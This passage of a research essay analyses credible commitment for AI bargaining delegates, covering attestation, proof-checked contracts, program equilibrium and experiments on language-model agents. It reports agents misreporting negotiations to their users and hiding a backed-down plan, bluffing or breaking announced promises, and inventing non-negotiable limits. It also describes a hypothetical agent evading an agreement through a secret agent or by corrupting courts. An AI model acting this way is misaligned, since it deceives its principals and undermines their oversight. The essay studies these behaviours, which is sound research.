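Inspection can also produce errors. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose the counterparty reads the delegate's instruction correctly 99 times out of 100. If it is sure that the principal always chooses the tough instruction, it will treat any soft reading as an error and offer the high split anyway. But then the principal would do better to choose the soft instruction, since some other counterparties make low offers regardless. If neither side randomises, then in the only equilibrium the principal chooses the soft instruction, and the counterparty ignores what it reads and offers low.

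Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomise and the result is close to that of perfectly visible commitment when the noise is small. The same is true of the four-unit bargain. If half of all counterparties give way to threats, and counterparties misread 1 percent of instructions, there is an equilibrium in which the principal chooses the soft instruction about once in 200 times. A counterparty that gives way to threats always offers the high split after reading a tough instruction, and slightly less than half the time after reading a soft one. The principal averages 1.49 units, compared with 1.5 when observation is perfect and 1 without commitment. With 10 percent errors, it still averages 1.4.

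Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions with students in a similar game. In the fifth and last round, 19 of 20 first movers chose to commit when the signal was wrong 1 percent of the time, and 14 of 20 did so when it was wrong 10 percent of the time. These results support van Damme and Hurkens, but Schlag (2001) examined a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes and found that under almost all of them, players can still end up in the equilibrium where moving first brings no advantage.

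A small charge for checking the instruction can do similar damage. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if a follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's action, payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower couldn't observe it. In the four-unit bargain, a commitment can survive a charge of 0.1 units if the principal chooses the soft instruction one time in twenty and the counterparties that give way check half the time. But in another equilibrium, nobody checks and the principal never commits. The principal can rule out this second equilibrium by making its instruction free and easy to verify.

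### What a counterparty could inspect

The principal could show the counterparty its instruction, but might then run a different one. A *trusted execution environment* is hardware that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying exactly which program ran (attestation). In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestation to prove that an agent's answers have passed through a particular published safety filter, without revealing the rest of the agent. In their tests, verification caught every change they made to the filter, the signed statement or the answer. The system made the agent about a third slower.

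For a bargaining delegate, the filter could be a few lines of code that block any deal below 3 units. The code could also read private information, which would help if counterparties suspect the delegate of inventing emergencies. An attested filter that allows a low split only after reading a statement signed by the bank could show that every exception is real, without revealing beforehand whether an exception applies today.

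Jin and colleagues warn that such a proof does not guarantee safety, because filters make mistakes and a developer can try to fool them. One of the filters they tested caught only 54 percent of unsafe content. A rule that checks a number is easier to get right, but it covers only deals that pass through the filter. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent with attested code can still silently acquire new tools. The principal could also bypass the filter by accepting the low split by telephone.

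Verifying the whole delegate is harder. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) explains that a user would need to know which model is running, any add-ons that modify it, and which tools and other agents it relies on. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes attestation as well suited to models that people run themselves. If the agent uses a large company's model over the internet, attestation would require the company to change how it serves the model, which is typically infeasible.

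A counterparty might be unable to predict what a delegate would do even if it knew exactly which model the delegate was. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä thinks that AI systems built by current methods may understand one another no better than people do. Giving a delegate different goals doesn't avoid the problem, because others must be able to verify those goals too. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation and letting outsiders see the details of the training.

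A counterparty could also test a copy of the delegate. A delegate that refuses only two thirds of low splits would refuse ten in a row less than 2 percent of the time, so ten refusals are fairly strong evidence that the delegate will hold. But the delegate might behave differently if it recognises a test, and the counterparty could use the copy to find arguments that make it give in.

Past conduct is easier to examine. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes ERC-8004, a technical standard that provides public registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and checks on their work. These records are useful only if the principal can't change the model or the instruction between deals, or start again under a new name after giving in. A delegate whose threats always work will also have no refusals on record. Leskelä adds that an agent may act honestly while the stakes are low, whatever it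 plans to do when they are high.

The most direct evidence would be proof that the delegate can't accept a low split. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system designed to give this kind of assurance. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Each time it uses one, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects a contract written in a formal language. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

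In their example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission. The contract requires a rating of at least 7 and the hotel has a 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The Airlock can block the booking without any information about why the agent wanted that hotel. The same would apply to a faithful delegate that has decided to accept a low split.

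The counterparty still has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the tools do. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds if all three are sound, but leave testing its practical use to later work. The contract must also cover every way of closing the deal. If the principal can sign without the Airlock, the proof shows only that the delegate won't accept.

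The principal must also be unable to amend the contract while an offer is open. In *Mediated Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) show how software on a public blockchain could deter an employer and a worker from renegotiating, without a trusted third party. Their method would need to be adapted to this bargain.

### Programs that read each other

If both sides can inspect each other's delegates, new kinds of agreement become possible. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed *program equilibrium* for games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's and then chooses an action. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, define a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by replacing only its own.

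Consider the two trading firms from earlier, but suppose they trade only once. Normally both would defect and earn 0, although each could earn 2 if both cooperated. Each firm now submits this program:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The programs match, so both firms earn 2. If one firm submits a program that always defects, the other program detects the difference and defects too, so the firm that cheated earns 0. Neither firm can gain by changing its program, even though the two firms will never meet again.

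This program is fragile because it defects over even a harmless difference in wording. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible approach, in which a program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

Program equilibrium works only if the program each side reads is the one that runs, and its owner cannot change it afterwards or act without it. The reader must also be able to work out what the program will do. Attestation and controls like the Airlock could help with every condition except the last.

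Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models 239 short programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and about 84 percent when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Newer models can probably do better. Even if counterparties misread 12 percent of instructions, the principal in the noisy version of the four-unit bargain could average about 1.37 units.

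These programs are far simpler than the language models that write them. A principal could therefore let a language model conduct the talks and leave the final decision to a short program the counterparty can read.

But mutual inspection, like choosing policies in advance, doesn't determine who gets the larger share. A program that refuses low splits can be in equilibrium with one that offers high splits to delegates that refuse low ones. A program that accepts any split can also be in equilibrium with one that always offers low splits.

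### Delegates that look for loopholes

Some agreements are much harder to turn into a simple rule. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, considers two firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence. They want to agree on minimum safety measures and share the profits, so that neither has a reason to skimp on safety. But each worries about what the other's AI agents will do later.

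Suppose one firm's agent wants to maximise the value of that firm's shares. It could create another agent that earns money in secret and sends it straight to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the first firm, so the other firm would struggle to claim its part even if it found out. The agent might also corrupt the courts. A firm can act only through its agents, so its promise to share profits is worth little if those agents will look for ways around it. O'Keefe concludes that the firms probably won't make the deal.

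A delegate that does what its principal wants may have a reason to evade any agreement that has become a burden, as well as to back down from a threat. A more capable delegate will find more ways to evade an agreement.

O'Keefe proposes that both firms use only *law-following* AI for their advanced agents, meaning AI that obeys the law even when its principal would gain by breaking it. A neutral third party, sworn to secrecy, would inspect the agents and how the firms develop them. The firms would also instruct their agents to treat the agreement as binding, and would resolve any ambiguity in favour of stricter limits on the agents. O'Keefe thinks this arrangement probably wouldn't be foolproof but would give each firm much more assurance.

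Each part deals with a different weakness. Law-following training covers evasions that nobody thought to list, such as the secret agent that pays shareholders. The instruction matters because the law may not treat an AI agent as bound by its principal's contract. The inspection gives the other firm evidence of the training and the instruction, which it can't see for itself. But the inspectors would have to judge how an opaque model will behave in situations they haven't tested, and they would need something like attestation to show that the inspected firm uses the agents they examined.

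A promise can work even if the counterparty is only partly sure that the delegate will keep it. The supplier in the earlier example spends 1 unit in the hope of being paid 2, so it expects to gain on average if it thinks the chance of payment is above one half.

The remedy does much less to make the threat to refuse low splits credible. A principal breaks no law by accepting a low split, so a law-following delegate is free to accept one too. The principal could sign a contract with a third party that forbids accepting low splits, but the two could then renegotiate it. The threat would then depend mostly on the instruction to treat the commitment as binding, which the principal can withdraw without wronging anyone.

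### Credible threats

Most of these methods work as well for coercion as for honest trade. A sealed system that can prove it will release a payment when the work is done could also prove that it will publish stolen files unless the victim pays. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that credible commitments can make threats more effective and suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for certain contracts.

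Leskelä thinks threats may be harder to verify than offers of cooperation, because verification often takes effort from both sides. A trading partner has a reason to make that effort, whereas the target of a threat may refuse to look at the evidence. But this protection against threats weakens as verification takes less effort, and users can verify Jin and colleagues' proofs in about 5 milliseconds. Leskelä also notes that simple automatic devices, which need little checking, are well suited to destructive threats.

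Law-following training is the only one of these methods that distinguishes between kinds of commitment. A law-following delegate would refuse to carry out blackmail, however firmly its principal had committed it to doing so. It could still carry out harsh but lawful threats, such as cutting off a supplier that depends on its principal.

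## What do present AI agents do when a commitment stops paying?

Language-model agents told to maximise a payout often abandon an announced action once another would bring a larger one, much as the argument about faithful delegates implies. But some models keep their word even at a loss, and in a series of simulated nuclear crises no model ever made a concession. Agents also break commitments without being tempted, for example by forgetting them or letting the wrong person cancel them.

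### Announcements that stop paying

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-round games with three to five players. Each model read the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made in public, and the other players' announcements, then chose its actual move. The researchers picked the announcements so that every model faced the same ones. The models were told to maximise their final payout, and nothing bound them to their announcements.

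In one of the games, Public Goods, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players then share it equally. With three players, each contributed token returns half a token to its contributor. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. But a player who announces five and contributes nothing ends up with 10 if the other two still contribute everything. A player always ends up with the most tokens by contributing nothing, so one who cared only about maximising tokens would break five of the six possible announcements (all except zero), or 83 percent.

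We can work out a similar benchmark for all six games. With three players, and assuming that the others do what they announced, deviating pays in about 64 percent of the scenarios. The models' actual rates were:

| Model | Announcements broken, all six games | Announcements broken, Public Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 41% |
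| Qwen3-235B | 56% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-5-nano | 54% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 52% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 33% | 0% |
| A pure maximiser | 64% | 83% |

Across all group sizes, the models broke 56.6 percent of their announcements. This figure depends heavily on the choice of games and doesn't measure how often AI agents break promises in general. The Public Goods column is more informative. Four models broke essentially every promise they could gain by breaking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke about half of them, and Qwen3-30B broke none. All nine models had the same goal in their instructions, so the premise that a delegate acts on its principal's present interest fits some of them much better than others.

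Qwen3-30B may simply have repeated whatever it had supposedly announced, rather than kept its word on principle. It also kept about 97 percent of its announcements in a game called Weakest Link, where changing its move would usually have benefited it without hurting anyone.

Many of the broken announcements did no harm. On average, the models deviated 72.9 percent of the time when doing so would pay them more without hurting the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when it would pay them more at the group's expense. So although their instructions mentioned only their own payout, most of the models seem to have given some weight to the other players, which a faithful delegate for a selfish principal would not have done.

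The models seldom described their deviations as breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 deviations on a five-point scale of awareness. For most models, most explanations scored low, and those with the lowest score didn't mention the announcement at all. Since the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, a model may have noticed the conflict without writing it down. But if the pattern is real, a principal can't rely on catching a delegate's retreat by searching its reasoning for words like "betray", because the delegate may compare payoffs without taking its promise into account.

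These models had no instruction to keep their word, so the experiment covers only delegates without one. The theory predicts the behavior of those delegates fairly well.

### Bluffs and changes of mind

An agent that breaks its word may have changed its mind or been bluffing from the start. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement of its own choosing and then picked its move. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. After each round, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

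The same model could break its announcements far more often in one game than in another. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of them in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3 percent in Weakest Link. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in Weakest Link but 61.9 percent in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone suffers a loss unless one player accepts a smaller one.

In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already written more than 90 percent of the breaks into their private plans. So these agents had mostly never made a commitment that they could be tempted to abandon. This fits the orthodox view of the toxin puzzle, since an agent that can't sincerely intend to do something can still say that it will. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan is only the model's own report and may not reflect what produced its choice.

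In the Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5 percent of the announcements it went back on. The share of announcements it broke rose from 10 percent in the first round to more than 30 percent by the fifth. It seems to have announced in good faith, seen that others were willing to volunteer and then left the work to them. This is the closest these games come to a delegate backing down after the other side has moved, but it isn't a pure case of time inconsistency because the agent had also learned about the other players.

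Repeated play often made agents more honest. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than a tenth by the end. But an agent can become more honest by changing what it announces instead of what it does. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally, and each does better individually by ordering the expensive dish. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish, but only 2 if all order the expensive one. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, nearly all of them began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while their payoffs stayed at 2.

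In groups made up only of Llama-4-Maverick agents, the agents broke 98.4 percent of their announcements in this game by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 on average. Agents can therefore break most of their announcements and still cooperate well.

Llama-4-Maverick agents did badly with other models. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one anyway. It seems to have relied on announcements that nothing backed. It did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

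### Plans dropped for no gain

Agents sometimes abandon a plan that is still worth following. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the test in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a reward of 2. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight models, varying whether the agent saw what others did and whether it played a child, an adult or an older person.

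The agent took the smaller reward in about one run in six. A reward-maximising agent would never have done this, because waiting carried no penalty. In the early steps, agents most often explained the decision as an impulse or craving. Near the end, they weighed benefits against drawbacks in 42 percent of explanations and mentioned fatigue or boredom in another 20 percent, even though the larger reward was only a few steps away.

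Some of this is acting, since agents playing children mentioned cravings far more often than agents playing older people, and the prompts told some agents that they craved marshmallows. Most of the models were also small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the late explanations resemble the case Holton worries about, in which a person who wants to give in finds an argument for it. An agent that can give a cost-benefit argument for taking 1 instead of 2 could surely give one for taking 1 instead of nothing.

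### Threats in simulated crises

If language models generally tended to back down, they should have done so in the 21 simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. Every turn, both leaders publicly signalled what they intended to do and then chose an actual move without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

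No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even the minimal one, in 329 turns of play. The most accommodating move any model made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence without conceding anything.

The models didn't carry out every threat, though. Overall, their moves matched their signals about 70 percent of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4's moves differed from its signals, they were usually more aggressive. When it chose a high-level escalation, it had signalled something milder 60 percent of the time and never anything harsher. GPT-5.2 sometimes bluffed. In one game it signalled a nuclear escalation but carried out only a conventional operation. In another, an opponent concluded that such bluffs had shattered GPT-5.2's credibility. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against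 another model.

The models often cited reputation as their reason for refusing to yield. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". A faithful delegate that would face later disputes could reason the same way. But the later disputes in these simulations were fictional, since each simulation ended with the crisis and no other rivals were playing.

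Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. In open-ended games, its median peak escalation was nuclear posturing. In games with a fixed end, the median was a threatened strategic strike, and the model won 75 percent of these games. A sudden escalation near the deadline could win the game, so the chain-store argument, which would suggest that deadlines make the model less aggressive, doesn't apply well here.

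Payne's results are evidence against the idea that present models are too agreeable to hold a hard position. They provide less evidence about how a faithful delegate would act after its threat failed. The models played leaders pursuing their own state's goals, some of whom were described in their profiles as bold or unpredictable, and nobody had specified how much a principal would lose from escalation. The models may therefore have escalated to win, rather than to keep a commitment despite a loss.

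The simulations also suggest that firmness may be less useful against AI opponents than the earlier examples assumed. The other side reduced its escalation after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves. In the four-unit bargain, the commitment is worth making only if more than a third of counterparties give way, so a rate of 25 percent would be too low. Nuclear crises are a poor guide to commercial bargaining, but a principal shouldn't assume that an AI counterparty will yield to a credible threat.

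### Who can talk an agent out of a promise

A principal that tells its delegate to keep a commitment also has to decide who can release the delegate from it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how six models respond when someone tries to release them from a promise in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later, either Alice, a colleague she has put in charge, an unrelated colleague, her manager or a bot tells the assistant not to bother. After some unrelated messages, the agenda becomes final, and the researchers check whether the assistant books the room.

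In this study the promise belongs to the person who received it, so only Alice, someone she names or someone the company's policy authorises can cancel it. An agent can therefore err by carrying out a promise after a valid release, or by dropping one because somebody without authority told it to. Wei and colleagues built 1,440 episodes and reported results for 1,080 of them. In half, the assistant's instructions included a paragraph explaining who could cancel a request and telling it to check doubtful cancellations with whoever made it.

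| Model | Acts despite a valid release, without policy | Same, with policy | Drops promise on an invalid release, without policy | Same, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 62% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 43% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 25% | 61% | 56% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 49% | 58% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 8% | 64% | 21% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 0% | 28% | 1% |

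The smaller models tended to act on cancelled promises. They acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few messages later. The cause was poor memory, though the behaviour looks like stubborn commitment, and the written policy did little to fix it.

Larger models remembered the cancellation but were too willing to accept one from anyone. Without the policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83 percent of episodes where an unrelated colleague directly told it to, and in every episode where the manager did. It was more careful with hints, and when one came from a colleague, it usually checked with Alice before acting. With the policy, it made almost no mistakes.

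Even when nobody cancelled anything and there was no policy, gpt-6-luna failed to keep 36 percent of its promises and Llama-3.1-8B failed to keep 64 percent. Some of these failures came from a badly specified task, in which the assistant had to post an announcement without having the text. Llama's high rate in the table is almost entirely forgetting, since it dropped promises about as often when nobody had interfered.

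Forgetting this often could defeat a threat. A delegate that forgot its instruction 36 percent of the time, and accepted whenever it did, would refuse only 64 percent of low splits. Deterring low splits requires refusing at least two thirds of them, so the threat would fail even though the delegate was never tempted to back down.

Wei and colleagues also let five of the models keep a *ledger*, a running list of what they had promised, to whom, and whether each promise was still open, and showed each model its ledger after every message. Without the policy, the ledger cut mistaken bookings by Qwen3.5-9B from 67 to 6 percent and by Gemma from 53 to 4 percent. But the models often recorded invalid cancellations as valid and then acted on them, and Qwen3.5-9B dropped far more promises than it did without the ledger. The ledger worked best together with the policy. Adding it raised gpt-6-luna's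 overall accuracy from 49 percent with the policy alone to 83 percent with both.

A list that records only whom the agent owes can make it more likely to carry out cancelled promises. Gemma did so in 74 percent of episodes with such a list and 53 percent without one. The list still showed an open commitment to Alice, who had made the request, after she withdrew it. Adding a line about the release brought the rate down to 32 percent.

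Letting the smaller models reason before they answered had much the same effect as using a larger model. Gemma went from acting on 53 percent of cancelled promises to 9 percent, but it also became more likely to accept cancellations from people without authority. Better reasoning seems to help an agent keep track of its commitments, but not recognize who has the authority to cancel them.

The policy's advice to check with the person who made the request would have to be removed for a delegate with a threat to keep. Asking Alice protects the promise because she would lose if the assistant dropped it, but a principal facing a low split would welcome the chance to release the delegate from its threat.

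In these episodes, keeping a promise never made the agent's principal worse off. They show whether models can follow rules about release, as a commitment instruction requires, but not whether models will follow those rules when doing so leaves the principal worse off.

### Giving an agent a goal its principal doesn't share

A principal could also try to change what its delegate cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* compares ways to make a threatened agent treat a harmless substitute as seriously as a real threat.

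The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with paired threats. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. An agent with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often. It should also keep ignoring pointless threats, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

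The researchers tried a plain prompt that explained the goal, further training on examples (fine-tuning), and a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model first decides whether a scenario contains a substitute threat. If so, the model rewrites that threat as the corresponding real one. A fresh copy of the model, which has been told nothing about substitutes, then decides how to respond.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure both brought the agent's responses to the two kinds of threat much closer together than the plain prompt did. The three-step procedure also changed the agent's other behaviour least. In ordinary situations where somebody might burn money, it shifted the agent's choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models.

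The researchers suggest why telling a model about the goal may not be enough. Telling it that a threat is only a substitute also reveals that nobody will get hurt, which may make the model less likely to give in. The three-step procedure avoids this by withholding that information when the model decides.

A commitment instruction in a prompt may have the same weakness. The delegate is told to refuse low splits, but it can also see that accepting one would bring its principal 1 unit. Leaving the final decision to a short program, as suggested earlier, would create a similar separation, because the model that can see what its principal would lose by refusing would not make the decision.

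The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old. Newer models follow complicated prompts better, so the advantage over prompting may have shrunk. The researchers also aimed to make an agent give in as often as before, not to make it hold out. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers had to rewrite their prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour. This suggests that a delegate's firmness can depend a good deal on wording unrelated to its principal's interests.

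### Negotiating with the principal present

Some agents claim firmer commitments than their users have made. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including the sale of a used car and the division of $100. In one version, the agent received a written description of its user's preferences and negotiated alone. In the other, it could consult the user privately and needed the user's consent to make a deal. Another language model played the user.

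Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 2.92 percent of runs when they negotiated alone and in 17.35 percent when a user was present. One user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

This is Schelling's tactic without a real commitment behind it, because the user could still approve a lower offer. The tactic was also only weakly related to how much the agent's side earned. The other agent may not take an unsupported claim that one cannot move any further seriously, as the theory of credible commitment would suggest.

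Agents with a user present did bargain harder in other ways. They made smaller concessions in six of the seven games, and their side earned 13.7 percent more on average and 25.9 percent more in the game of dividing $100. The gain disappeared when the user replied only with neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". About half of it remained when the user gave real answers at the start and neutral ones afterwards. The gain therefore probably came from the information the user supplied rather than from being watched.

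When a user was present, the agent gave that user an inaccurate or incomplete account of the negotiation in about 13 percent of runs. One agent pushed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Another backed down from its own stated plan and hid this from its user. It had said it would make a counteroffer, but it accepted the other side's proposal instead and then blamed "the system".

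These errors matter for a principal that keeps the final decision for itself. As we saw, such a principal should refuse permission to accept a low split only if the delegate wrongly rules out a better offer more than a third of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported something to its user in 46 percent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.3 percent. These rates aren't directly comparable with that threshold, because not all of the errors concerned the other side's willingness to improve its offer. But they suggest that a principal with a reliable model will usually believe its delegate and allow the low split, while a principal with an unreliable one may have reason to refuse.

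### A failed threat that is costly to keep

None of the experiments above quite tests the case that started the argument, where a faithful delegate's one-off threat has failed and carrying it out would lose the principal a unit that the principal wants. Most of them test promises and announcements. Payne's simulations included real threats, but no principal who would clearly have been better off if the model had dropped them.

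Experiments with the ultimatum game, a one-round bargain like the four-unit one, come closer, since language models often reject low offers in it, as noted earlier. But a model that refuses because it dislikes unfair offers isn't keeping a commitment, and it might start accepting them if told that its principal cares only about money. Pan and colleagues included a similar game, but they let the two sides exchange several offers and compared payouts, which doesn't isolate the decision to refuse a final low offer.

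The results are hard to combine because the models span several generations, from 2023 to the second half of 2026. Even within one family, Wei and colleagues found that a larger model made the opposite mistake from a smaller one. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly wide gap between models in a different kind of failure, where an assistant promises something it has no means of doing, such as sending a reminder tomorrow when it can't run again until the user writes. Four small models with no tools and no information about their own limits made such promises, or falsely claimed to have done the task, in 45.9 percent of responses, compared with 4.4 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. A delegate that breaks such a promise hasn't given in to anything, so tests of commitment need to exclude these cases.

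A fairly simple direct test would have a delegate play the four-unit bargain once, for a principal that says it cares only about units and will never bargain again. Some delegates would get no instruction about low splits, some would be told to refuse them, and some would be told to refuse them but also that the principal will want the 1 unit once a low split is offered. The counterparty would know the instruction and offer the low split anyway. Researchers could then raise the value of a unit from one dollar to a million, to see whether more money makes the delegate accept, and give it a chance to ask for permission or let another agent accept.

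About a hundred low offers in each condition would give a rough answer. If a delegate refused 80 of them, its true refusal rate would probably lie between 72 and 88 percent, above the two thirds needed to deter a low offer. If it refused only when the stakes were small, the principal could leave small threats to the delegate but would have to protect large ones in some other way.
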